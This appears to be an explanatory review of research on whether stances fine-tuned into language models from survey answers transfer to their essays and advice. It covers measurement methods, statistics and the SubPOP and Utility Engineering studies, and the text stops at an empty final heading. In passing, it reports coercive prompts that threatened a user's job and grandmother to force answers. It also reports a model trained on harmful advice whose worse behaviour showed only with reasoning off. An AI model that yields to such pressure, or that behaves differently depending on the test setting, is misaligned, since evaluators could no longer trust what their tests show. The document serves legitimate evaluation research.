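# Do opinions trained through survey and forced-choice answers carry over into a language model's essays and advice?

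## What it means to train a model on survey answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers can train a model to give particular answers to opinion questions, such as always favouring more spending on education, or to spread its answers across the options the way the American public does. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, wanted to predict how groups of Americans would answer poll questions before anyone runs the poll. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, study what a model loses when its training favours one side of a disagreement over values. Both teams train on forced-choice questions, which a person answers by picking one of the options supplied. The most common kind is a survey question with fixed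 options. Assistants mostly produce free-form text, which is anything written without supplied options, including short opinions, essays and advice. Researchers have to test whether a position that a model learned from picking options also appears in its essays and advice.

### Tokens, weights and fine-tuning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "umbrella" may split into "um" and "brella" (Jo, 2026, *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*). Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An essay takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds. The probability of a longer string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed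 given the text before it. If "um" has a probability of 0.02 and "brella" has a probability of 0.9 after "um", then "umbrella" has a probability of 0.018.

The model computes these probabilities using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network, which the training procedure adjusts when the model makes mistakes. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a target answer. The training procedure computes the probability the model gives to the target answer and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, this lowers the combined probability of the other answers by the same amount.

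Training a model on survey answers adjusts its weights rather than adding an opinion as a rule. The same weights produce the letter A after a survey question and every essay the model writes. Making one answer to one prompt more likely can therefore change the model's responses to very different prompts, and the training data alone do not show how far the change extends.

The model that fine-tuning starts from also matters. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a body of text, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) puts at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, code, web pages and archives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the resulting pretrained model, or base model, as a predictive model of its training documents. It continues a news article when given the opening, and it may follow a poll question with an answer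 or with the next poll question.

Developers then turn the pretrained model into an instruction-tuned assistant by fine-tuning it on curated dialogues in which an assistant responds well to a user's requests. They commonly add a stage that rewards the responses people prefer. This training gives the assistant habits that the pretrained model lacks, often including a reluctance to take sides on contested questions. Suh and colleagues start their survey training from pretrained models, while Jo starts from a small assistant, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct. Because the starting models differ, the two studies are harder to compare directly, even though their survey questions are similar.

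### One survey question and its possible answers

Jo illustrates the format with a question from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew asked people what priority they would give to increasing spending on education if they were deciding what the federal government should do to improve life for future generations. The model receives the question as plain text, followed by four lettered options on separate lines and the word "Answer:". Its answer is the set of probabilities it then assigns to the letters. Pew's figures for how the public responded are not in the prompt and serve only as the training target.

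| Answer letter | Option sentence | One-sided target | Distribution target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A top priority | 100% | 53.8% |
| B | An important, but not a top priority | 0% | 34.0% |
| C | A lower priority | 0% | 8.2% |
| D | Should not be done | 0% | 3.9% |

A training answer can take three forms. The shortest is the answer letter, a single token that stands for an option. Jo trains on letters alone for the survey questions, so the training answers contain no words about schools or money. The text that makes "A" an opinion is all in the prompt, and the fine-tuning only changes which letter follows.

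Dierking and colleagues use the option sentence, which is the full wording of an option. Their questions concern everyday decisions, such as whether to fix a trip's itinerary in advance or leave the plans open to change. The training prompt lists both options without letters and tells the model to reply with exactly one of them. Every question appears twice, once with the options in each order, so that an option's position gives no clue to the right answer. The researchers score each sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then dividing the result by the sum of the results for both sentences. Training on that ratio makes one sentence more likely relative to the other, but it doesn't directly train the model to write either sentence when the prompt doesn't list them.

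The third form is a written reply in ordinary prose. *Polypersona* (2025), for example, fine-tunes several fairly small models to write survey responses and scores the results partly by how much wording they share with reference answers. Written replies are closer in format to the essays and advice that assistants produce, so a shift in free-form text after training on them is less surprising. But a person or another model has to write the replies. Each reply also has a tone, a length and usually some reasons along with the opinion, so it is hard to tell which of these the model learned.

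Answers in any of these forms can be used to train a model by imitation or by comparison. In a comparison, the training procedure gets a favoured and a rejected answer to the same prompt and makes the favoured one more likely relative to the other. Dierking and colleagues try both approaches. *PLURAL* (2026) uses only comparisons and trains a separate model for each country, with comparisons generated from the survey responses of people there.

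### One side's answers or the public's spread

The last two columns of the table show different training targets. With a one-sided target, the same side is the right answer on every question. The figures in that column are for a hypothetical researcher who wants the model to favour education spending. Dierking and colleagues use one-sided targets, training a separate model for each end of six scales of cultural values, such as individual choice versus loyalty to the group. This kind of training has no natural stopping point until the favoured answer has all the probability, because the measured error keeps shrinking until then.

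A distribution target gives the share of a human group that chose each option. With this target, the error is smallest when the model's probabilities match those shares, so a perfectly trained model would answer A in about 54 of 100 draws and D in about four. Suh and colleagues add a description of the group to the prompt, such as people living in the American South, so the same survey question has a separate correct distribution for each group.

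Some training data look one-sided but are not. A researcher may keep only a group's most common answer and assign it 100 per cent, which Suh and colleagues call one-hot encoding. On the education question, this would give the same target as the one-sided column of the table. Over a whole survey, however, a group's most common answers can lean left on health care and right on crime, so the model learns a profile of the group instead of one side's views. Another method repeats each question in the training data, pairing it with each answer as often as people gave it, which amounts to training on the distribution of answers.

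The distinction affects what a later test should look for. With a one-sided target, the trained stance, meaning the position that the fine-tuning answers favour, is clear. In the table's distribution target, a little over half of the public wants education to be a top priority and the rest does not. It is much less obvious what a single essay should say after training on that target, and the answer depends partly on what the developer wants the model for.

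### Four steps away from the training data

Transfer means that the trained stance appears in a format or on a subject that was not in the training data. Suppose a model has learned to favour education spending by training on questions with lettered answers. There are four places to look for the effect, each less like the training data than the last.

The test closest to the training is an unseen question in the same format, say on student loans, again with options A to D. Researchers set these questions aside before training starts, but studies differ a good deal in how similar they are to the training questions. Jo sets aside a random 15 per cent for the final test, so the same topics appear in both training and testing. Dierking and colleagues hold back all questions on work and family, plus a third of the questions on other areas of life. Suh and colleagues also test on a different survey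 from another institution.

A bigger change is to keep the question but remove the options, as Dierking and colleagues do with the instruction "Explain your view in a few sentences." The model then has to word its own answer, and it may take a position that wasn't among the options, or no position. Scoring is also harder, because a person or another model has to read the answer and rate its position.

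Essays and arguments on the subject are even further from the survey answers used in training. A user might ask for an opinion column about the federal budget or an outline of the debate over school funding. The request fixes part of the position, so a column requested in favour of higher spending will argue for it whatever the fine-tuning did. Any effect of the training can only appear in what the user left open, such as the order of the arguments, which objections the model answers, or the conclusion of an essay on an open question.

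Advice is furthest from the training data when the request only implies the subject. For example, a town councillor asks what to do with a budget surplus and doesn't mention schools. Or a user asks for help planning ten days in Portugal, and a model trained to favour fixed itineraries schedules every afternoon. Neither user asked for an opinion, and they may not notice that the answer contains one. *PLURAL* tests its models on open-ended, real-world dilemmas for a related reason, namely that answers to direct questions can differ from actions.

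Success at one of these steps does not show success at the next. A model may do well on unseen lettered questions because fine-tuning changed how it treats public spending wherever the subject comes up. Or fine-tuning may have changed only how it answers lettered questions, so that it finds the option that favours spending and outputs the letter beside it. Both changes would produce the same score on these questions, and the difference would show only when the options were removed.

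Training on survey answers could also change the opinions in a model's essays, because the model produces both in the same way. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Too Open for Opinion?* that a model generates text token by token whether the question is closed or open, and that the difference lies in how the researcher structures the prompt. This shared process makes transfer possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a model can learn to respond differently to differently structured prompts, and a lettered list is very easy to recognise.

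A model that doesn't express a trained opinion in one kind of response may still express it in another. For example, an assistant may decline to give a view when a user asks for one outright but still lean to one side when it recommends something. Each kind of response therefore needs its own test, which compares the model with the same model before fine-tuning, because it may already have leaned that way.

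### Cheap answers and written uses

Most of this training and testing uses only forced-choice questions, for practical reasons. Pollsters have already collected the answers, and Suh and colleagues note that openly available, structured survey data make supervised training relatively straightforward. Closed answers are also easy to score. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how models handle value dilemmas, attributes the popularity of multiple-choice questions to their clear options, and adds that people who assess open answers often disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Ma and colleagues re-examined 53 studies from an earlier review of research that uses models to simulate people, and found that only 11 included any open text and only four relied mainly on it. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that simulations concentrate on closed answers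 even though developers typically train the models to generate open-ended text.

People mostly want text from assistants. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of them. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, these were still the three leading uses in 2026, although images and other media had grown to 7.8 per cent of messages.

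Personal advice is a smaller but substantial category. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 to see what guidance people wanted. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that people asked for personal advice in about 6 per cent of the conversations Anthropic reviewed, and that health and careers each accounted for roughly a quarter of those requests. People asked whether to take a job offer, leave a relationship or move to another city. Such decisions often involve the kinds of trade-offs found in the survey questions, such as between security and freedom or between one's own plans and the family's, but they don't come with a list of options.

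## How a stance in written text is measured

In early 2024, researchers usually measured a language model's political opinions by giving it a questionnaire and recording the options it picked. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the answers stayed the same without the options. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". It has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that used this test on language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option.

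The team first gave all 62 propositions to ten models, including versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They listed the four options but did not tell the models to choose one. Four models never picked an option, and a fifth picked one only once. A Mistral model picked one most often, for 75.8 per cent of the propositions. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the answers that their scoring program had rejected. In 95 of these, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. It set out both sides in 63 and refused to answer in only six. It argued for one side in 22, so discarding the rejected answers would have lost some of the positions the team was looking for.

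Next the researchers added increasingly forceful instructions to choose an option. The mildest was to answer only with the label. The harshest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 almost never complied with any of them, while GPT-3.5 picked an option at least 80.6 per cent of the time. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned a lost job. The number of opinions a study could record therefore depended on an instruction that earlier papers often did not print. When the researchers changed only the opening question, for example from "your opinion" to "your view", GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions.

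For the written test, the team removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model for blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, most of the multiple-choice prompts produced agreement and most of the writing prompts produced disagreement. No proposition moved the other way, which suggests an effect of the format rather than a separate change of opinion on each proposition. It is unclear whether lists of options encourage agreement or opinion pieces encourage disagreement. The writing prompts also told the model to take a clear stance, so the experiment does not show how often these models would take a side in an ordinary essay.

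Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison on a larger scale in *LLM Tropes*. They collected 156,240 answers to the 62 propositions from six models, using 420 prompts that combined different instructions with different personas, such as someone on the far left or someone aged 65. They measured the distance between the formats by adding up the absolute differences in the shares of answers that agreed, disagreed or did neither, then halving the total. If a model agrees, disagrees and does neither in 70, 20 and 10 per cent of its multiple-choice answers and in 30, 40 and 30 per cent of its written ones, the distance is 0.4. Llama 3 tended to agree when it had options and disagreed, refused or stayed neutral more often when it wrote freely. The distance was smallest for left-leaning personas in all six models.

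Wright and colleagues also grouped similar sentences to find recurring arguments. On social questions, 32 of these arguments appeared whichever political orientation the prompt assigned. A rating of a text's stance misses this overlap. Fine-tuning could change a model's conclusions but leave its arguments largely unchanged, and the rating would show only the new conclusions.

### Format effects in newer models

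Multiple-choice and written answers still diverge in recent models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models answered on a five-point scale and, in separate prompts, in up to 50 words of text. For the seven models with downloadable weights, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 per cent of cases. In the other cases, a researcher's reading of the model's position would have depended on which format they used.

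Which format was steadier depended on the wording being tested. Swapping a politically loaded term for its rival, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", reversed the side these seven models took in 24.0 per cent of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8 per cent of written pairs. But questions with a built-in assumption, such as the claim that immigration takes jobs from American workers, shifted written answers more than multiple-choice answers in eight of the ten models.

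Answer format can also change which model looks most biased. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three small models the same questions with answer options, with agreement scales and with free-text answers. Mistral 7B gave the most stereotyped answers of the three when it chose from options and the least stereotyped when it wrote freely. Free text lowered measured bias partly because the models more often avoided a definite answer.

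The lowest agreement comes from a test called STONIC. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a median rank correlation of 0.037 between a model's values on a questionnaire and in its free text. The sample was small (n = 14), and the paper also cites work that found the two formats fairly consistent.

All of these models had their developers' ordinary training, without extra training on opinions. A mismatch between survey answers and essays after opinion training is therefore weak evidence that the trained stance failed to transfer, because the mismatch may have existed before that training.

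### Choosing requests and sampling texts

To measure a stance in essays, researchers first need requests that leave the position open. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) took 3,916 writing requests from real chatbot conversations, removed the subject from each, and inserted 212 political issues in neutral, positive and negative wordings, which gave about 2.5 million prompts. Chalkidis (2026) argues in *Templated or fully synthetic?* that one-sided requests mostly measure compliance, so the neutral prompts matter most for testing transfer.

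Neutral prompts are hard to write. Chalkidis rated answers from GPT 5.4 mini on a scale from −2 to +2. On climate questions, a negative score meant that the text stressed the urgency of action. Answers to information requests built from templates, with the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response" inserted, averaged −1.63. Answers to equivalent requests written entirely by another model averaged −0.39. Chalkidis's explanation is that the inserted phrase already implies that climate change is serious. Across 18 combinations of topic and task, answers to neutral templates were on average 0.48 points from neutral, compared with 0.07 for the fully written requests. Using the same prompts before and after fine-tuning removes part of this problem, but if a prompt already pushes the untuned model close to the end of the scale, there is little room for a trained stance to show.

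Researchers also have to decide whether to tell the model to take a position. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) had models respond to politicians' social media posts. A direct request did not always produce a clear stance, so the final prompts had the model identify the post's main position first. An instruction to take a clear stance makes scoring easier, but it overrides the neutrality norm, an assistant's trained habit of declining to state opinions or of presenting several sides. An experiment that uses the instruction can show which side the model takes when it has to choose. Leaving it out also lets researchers see whether fine-tuning made the model more willing to take a side.

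Because the software draws each token at random, one prompt can produce essays with different conclusions, so researchers usually collect several. For *IssueBench*, Röttger and colleagues collected five texts per prompt. Researchers can remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how varied the draws are, to zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless zero is the setting under study. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 always answers yes at temperature zero. Fine-tuning that raised this probability to 0.95 would not change the answers, but a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 would change them all from no to yes.

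### Rating the texts

A stance judge, either a language model or a human coder, then rates which position each text takes and how strongly. The *IssueBench* scale runs from 1, for a text that presents only the positive aspects of an issue, to 5, for one that presents only the negative. Texts rated 2 or 4 overwhelmingly favour one side but briefly mention the other, and neutral or ambivalent texts get a 3. Chalkidis lowered the threshold for a 2 or a 4 from about 90 per cent one-sided to about 75 per cent, so that texts with a distinct but moderate lean would not be rated 3.

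Refusals need their own category, because refusing to write is different behaviour from writing a balanced essay. Leaving refusals out of the average can also distort it. In one part of their study, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues got usable answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for only 59 per cent of prompts, even after repeated attempts, and answers were missing more often when the prompt described a conservative user. They dropped the model from that analysis and reported its refusals separately. A model fine-tuned on survey answers to output one letter may also do so when a user asks for an essay. Researchers should count these malformed texts separately too, since a judge that has to choose a number may well rate them as neutral.

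Before relying on a model judge, researchers compare its ratings with human ones. In the 2024 Political Compass study, GPT-4 matched the human labels for 99 to 100 per cent of 200 texts. The task was fairly easy, because the prompts had demanded a clear stance and 79 per cent of the texts disagreed with the proposition. The judge that Wright and colleagues used was 87 per cent accurate. For *IssueBench*, two people labelled 500 texts and disagreed on only 14. The best of 13 candidate judges scored 0.77 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight. It scored 0.88 when the researchers merged the "only" and "mostly" categories, and it almost never mistook one side for the other.

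A single judge may be biased, so newer studies often use three. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took the median of three ratings from judges that were not told which model had written the text. On 200 texts, the median fell on the same side as the human rating 80.5 per cent of the time. Pairs of judges put 70 to 78 per cent of texts from the seven downloadable models in the same broad category (for, neutral or against), but only 40 to 58 per cent of those from the three closed models. Chalkidis's judges also agreed less about the answers to fully written requests, which he attributes to more hedging. Good agreement on blunt opinion pieces therefore does not guarantee good agreement on the cautious essays that assistants tend to write, so it makes sense to check the judge on texts from the fine-tuned model itself.

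The final step is to compare the fine-tuned model with the untuned one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that a judge's errors cancel in this comparison if they are the same for both models. They may not cancel if fine-tuning also makes the essays shorter or vaguer. Kaplan studied models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice and mainly compared them with the same model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. This separates the effect of the content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. An opinion experiment could do the same by training a second model on the opposite side's answers.

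Kaplan also found that test settings can hide a change. One of his models could reason step by step before answering. After training on data that were three-quarters harmful, it behaved like the model trained on correct advice when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers on one set of questions was 30 percentage points lower.

### What an average conceals

Suppose a researcher asks three models to write 100 essays each on education spending, then rates every essay on the five-point scale from 1 (only supports more spending) to 5 (only opposes it).

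| Model's essays | Rated 1 | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Refused | Mean rating | Average distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neutral | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Evenly split | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mostly refused | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 5.0 without refusals; 3.4 if they count as 3 | 2.0 without refusals; 0.4 if they count as 3 |

The first two models have the same mean, even though the first writes only balanced essays and the second only one-sided ones. Merzlyakova and colleagues found this pattern in real answers. When their models rated statements about ambiguous situations on agreement scales, the average bias was often close to zero, but many individual answers were at the two extremes. They therefore also reported the share of answers that strongly agreed with the stereotype.

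*Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) avoids the cancellation by averaging each answer's distance from neutral, as in the last column. But its index counts refusals as neutral, so a model can lower its score by refusing more often. The paper's separate measure of how consistently a model repeats its answers distinguishes refusals from neutral answers.

The distance from neutral measures how strongly a model takes sides but not which side it takes, so it cannot replace the mean in a test of a trained stance. The simplest solution is to report the share of texts in every category. *IssueBench* comes close to this by counting the issues on which at least half of a model's texts get the same rating. GPT-4o-mini met this threshold on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 69 of these the shared rating was neutral.

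Averaging over subjects can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. Similarly, a single left-right score might not show that a model had learned a group's mix of left-wing and right-wing answers.

### How many essays a comparison needs

Suppose that 50 of 100 essays from an untuned model favour more education spending, and 60 of 100 do so after fine-tuning. Whether the increase reflects a real change depends on the standard error, which is roughly how far a result typically lands from the true value by chance. In Miller's formulas, the standard error of a share *p* among *n* independent essays is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.050 before fine-tuning and 0.049 after. The standard error of the difference is √(0.050² + 0.049²), or 0.07.

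The rise of 10 percentage points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require for statistical significance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 24. An experiment of this size would detect a true rise of 10 points about three times in ten.

The chance of detecting a real effect is called power, and researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent. Kaplan puts the smallest change that a test can detect with this power at 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power. For a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, the standard error with *n* essays per model is √(0.49/*n*), since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.49. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to the rise of 0.10 gives about 385 essays per model. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent would take about 1,560 per model.

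These figures assume that the essays are independent, but essays from the same prompt are not. Didenko and colleagues cite a standard correction from survey research, which multiplies the required number of essays by 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of essays per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With five essays per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 3, so the required number rises from 385 to 1,155. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

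Giving both models the same prompts reduces the standard error, because a prompt that leads one model to write favourable essays tends to do the same with the other. In the example, with one essay per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, the standard error falls from 7 points to about 5.

Researchers can check such estimates by sampling an unchanged model twice. Two samples from the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models (*evalci*, 2026). On one set of 180 questions, Kaplan's repeated samples typically differed by about 3 points. The judge accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in his comparisons, and the models accounted for most of the rest, so more questions would have improved precision more than a better judge.

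A finding of no change needs the same arithmetic. Kaplan reports how large a change the data can't rule out, using the smallest range centred on zero that contains the 90 per cent confidence interval. If 50 of 100 independent essays favoured more spending before fine-tuning, and 50 of another 100 did afterwards, that range would extend about 12 percentage points in each direction.

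## Survey fine-tuning that predicts unseen questions: SubPOP

Suh and colleagues trained models to predict the survey answers of different groups of Americans, using a dataset they built called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from 53 rounds of the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's regular national survey. For each question, it gives the share of people in each of 22 groups who chose each option. The groups include women, Hispanics, atheists and people with incomes under $30,000. That makes about 70,000 answer distributions, one for each group on each question.

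The researchers then tested the models on two sets of new questions. OpinionQA has about 500 contentious questions from 14 other rounds of the Pew survey. The other set has 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago runs with its own respondents and methods.

### How the training works

The prompt describes the group through a question that the model appears to have already answered. For Southerners, the question is "Which part of the United States do you currently live in?", followed by four regions and the answer "C. South". For atheists, the question is about religion. The prompt then has an instruction to keep previous answers in mind and the survey question with its lettered answers.

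Training compares the model's probabilities for the answer letters with the group's real answers. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

KL = Σ *h* ln(*h*/*m*)

Here *h* is the share of the group that chose an option, *m* is the probability the model assigns to that option's letter, and the sum covers all the options. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Suh and colleagues use the forward version, which weights each option by its human share. The loss becomes very large if many people chose an option and the model assigns its letter a probability near zero, so training pushes the model to give some probability to every common answer.

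KL ignores the order of the options. If most people answered "somewhat likely", a prediction of "very unlikely" is further off than one of "very likely", but KL can rate the two equally. The team therefore scored the models with the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by how far it moves and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. For ordered options one step apart, it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' cumulative shares.

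| | Option A (at 1) | Option B (at 2) | Option C (at 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model's probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| KL term | 0.458 | 0 | −0.183 | 0.275 |
| Cumulative human share | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | |
| Cumulative model probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | |
| Absolute difference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

In this example, KL is about 0.27 nats and the Wasserstein distance is 0.6, because 0.3 of the probability moves two steps, from C to A. If B and C swapped places on the scale, that probability would move only one step, so the distance would fall to 0.3, but KL would not change.

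Researchers often rescale the distance so that questions with many options don't dominate the average. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), for instance, normalises it for each question. Dividing by the largest possible distance, which is 2 here, would turn the 0.6 into 0.3. The SubPOP averages are low enough to suggest a similar rescaling, although the paper's formula doesn't include one.

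### Results on new questions and new groups

The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between each model's predictions and the real answers of the 22 groups. The "before" columns show results with the same style of prompt but no fine-tuning.

| Model | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
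| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Giving every option the same probability would score 0.178 on OpinionQA, hardly worse than the untuned Llama-2-7B. Two samples of people from the same group would also differ, so a score of zero isn't a realistic goal. The researchers estimated that difference by repeatedly resampling each group's respondents, which gave an average distance of 0.031. Fine-tuning closed about 47 per cent of the gap between Llama-2-7B's original score and 0.031.

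The distances fell by 32 to 40 per cent on OpinionQA and by 39 to 42 per cent on the General Social Survey. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 46 per cent, which is higher than any of these averages.) The similar gains on the second survey suggest that the models learned more than how Pew words its questions. But the gains varied by subject. For Llama-2-7B, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on questions about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on questions about guns, which were not the main topic of any training survey.

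Most of the improvement came from training on the full distribution of each group's answers. Llama-2-7B scored 0.106 on OpinionQA when trained this way and 0.163 when trained only on each group's most common answer (lower is better). The amount of data mattered less. A quarter of the training set produced 72 to 78 per cent of the total improvement in the three smaller models. The researchers estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reach 0.07, which is still more than twice the human floor.

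Llama-2-7B also improved on groups that were missing from its training data. SubPOP has no age groups, for example, but fine-tuning closed an average of 45 per cent of the gap for the four age groups in OpinionQA. Across all 23 new groups, the average was 43 per cent, with the smallest gains for people in the "other" racial category and for Orthodox Christians.

A model could score better on every group just by learning how Americans in general answer surveys. To check whether this had happened, Suh and colleagues described one group in the prompt and compared the predictions with another group's real answers. People's answers differ more the further apart their education levels are. The untuned model's predictions didn't follow this pattern, but the fine-tuned model's did, even though the training data covered only two of the six education levels. Training on many groups thus made the model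 respond better to descriptions of them. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, by contrast, one-sided training made models harder to steer towards the other side.

### National populations

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used nearly the same method to predict the distribution of answers in each country. Their data come from the World Values Survey, which asked people in 66 countries about subjects such as family, religion and politics between 2017 and 2022. They trained seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries. The prompt asks how someone from a given country, such as "someone from Andorra", would answer, and the training again uses KL divergence on the answer letters.

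The table shows their results for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Test | Pretrained, before | Pretrained, after | Assistant, before | Assistant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, African countries | 0.768 | 0.858 | 0.650 | 0.881 |
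| Training questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.781 | 0.877 | 0.657 | 0.890 |
| New questions, training countries | 0.749 | 0.770 | 0.585 | 0.777 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.770 | 0.781 | 0.584 | 0.784 |

The African and medium-GDP countries were not in the training data. Both versions predicted these countries' answers to the training questions fairly well but did worse on new questions, which were all about politics. On the new questions, the pretrained model gained only 0.01 to 0.02. The assistant gained about 0.2, but it started much lower and finished only slightly ahead. Much of its gain may have come from no longer putting too much probability on one letter, rather than from learning about political opinion. SubPOP's better results on new questions may partly reflect its much larger set of training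 questions.

Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in each prompt with a random one. The fine-tuned assistant's average score fell from 0.823 to 0.786, still far above the 0.613 it scored with the right country before fine-tuning. Most of the improvement didn't depend on the country, and probably came from learning how people anywhere tend to answer such questions. All the models also made countries look more alike than they are. Fine-tuning made the pretrained Llama's predictions slightly more varied across countries, but the assistant's less varied.

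Some of the learning was tied to the layout of the question. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the assistant's score fell from 0.881 to 0.820 on training questions in African countries, and from 0.777 to 0.753 on new questions in the training countries. These losses are smaller than the gains from training, but shuffling the options is a much smaller change than removing them.

### Pretrained models and assistants

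Suh and colleagues also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Before training, it scored 0.308 on OpinionQA, much worse than a uniform guess, because it put most of its probability on a single letter such as A. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.109, close to the pretrained model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey, the chat version still did worse than the pretrained model, scoring 0.148 compared with 0.121.

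In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the assistant performed slightly better than the pretrained model after the survey training. The two studies suggest that an assistant's earlier training doesn't prevent it from learning answer distributions, at least when it outputs letters. They don't show whether the assistant's neutrality norm survives the survey training, because neither team asked the models for written opinions.

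### Training towards a simulated citizen assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to preferences. They asked models to choose between two outcomes, labelled A and B, drawn from a list that ranged from receiving a kayak to a national carbon tax. They wanted to replace one model's preferences with those of a citizen assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate on public questions.

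Their assembly was simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. For each pair of outcomes, the model played six citizens with ages, jobs, incomes and other details from US census data, and with a randomly assigned political party. Each citizen voted, and the vote shares became the training target, so if four of the six chose A, the target probability for A was two-thirds. The target therefore reflects another model's estimate of what Americans prefer, based on only six votes per pair.

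The team used 10,196 of these questions to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept 2,550 for testing. The model's choice matched the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of the test questions before training and 90.6 per cent afterwards. The test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, so they mainly tested new pairings rather than new subjects. Mazeika and colleagues also report less political bias after training, but they measured this with forced choices between policies.

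The team's only test of free-form text measured consistency. They asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether its answer matched the option it ranked highest in forced choices. The two matched 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 30.0 per cent afterwards. The team took this to mean that the model still used its preferences in free-form answers. But the test compares the model's written answers with its own rankings, not the assembly's. If training left its ranking of paintings unchanged, the model could score the same without any assembly preference appearing in its text.

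The training method may also have reduced transfer to essays. Alongside the assembly's choices, Mazeika and colleagues used a large collection of ordinary instructions and added a penalty whenever the model's internal activity on them moved away from the original model's. The penalty was meant to preserve general performance, but it probably also discourages changes in how the model handles ordinary writing requests.

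### Predicting an answer and holding a view

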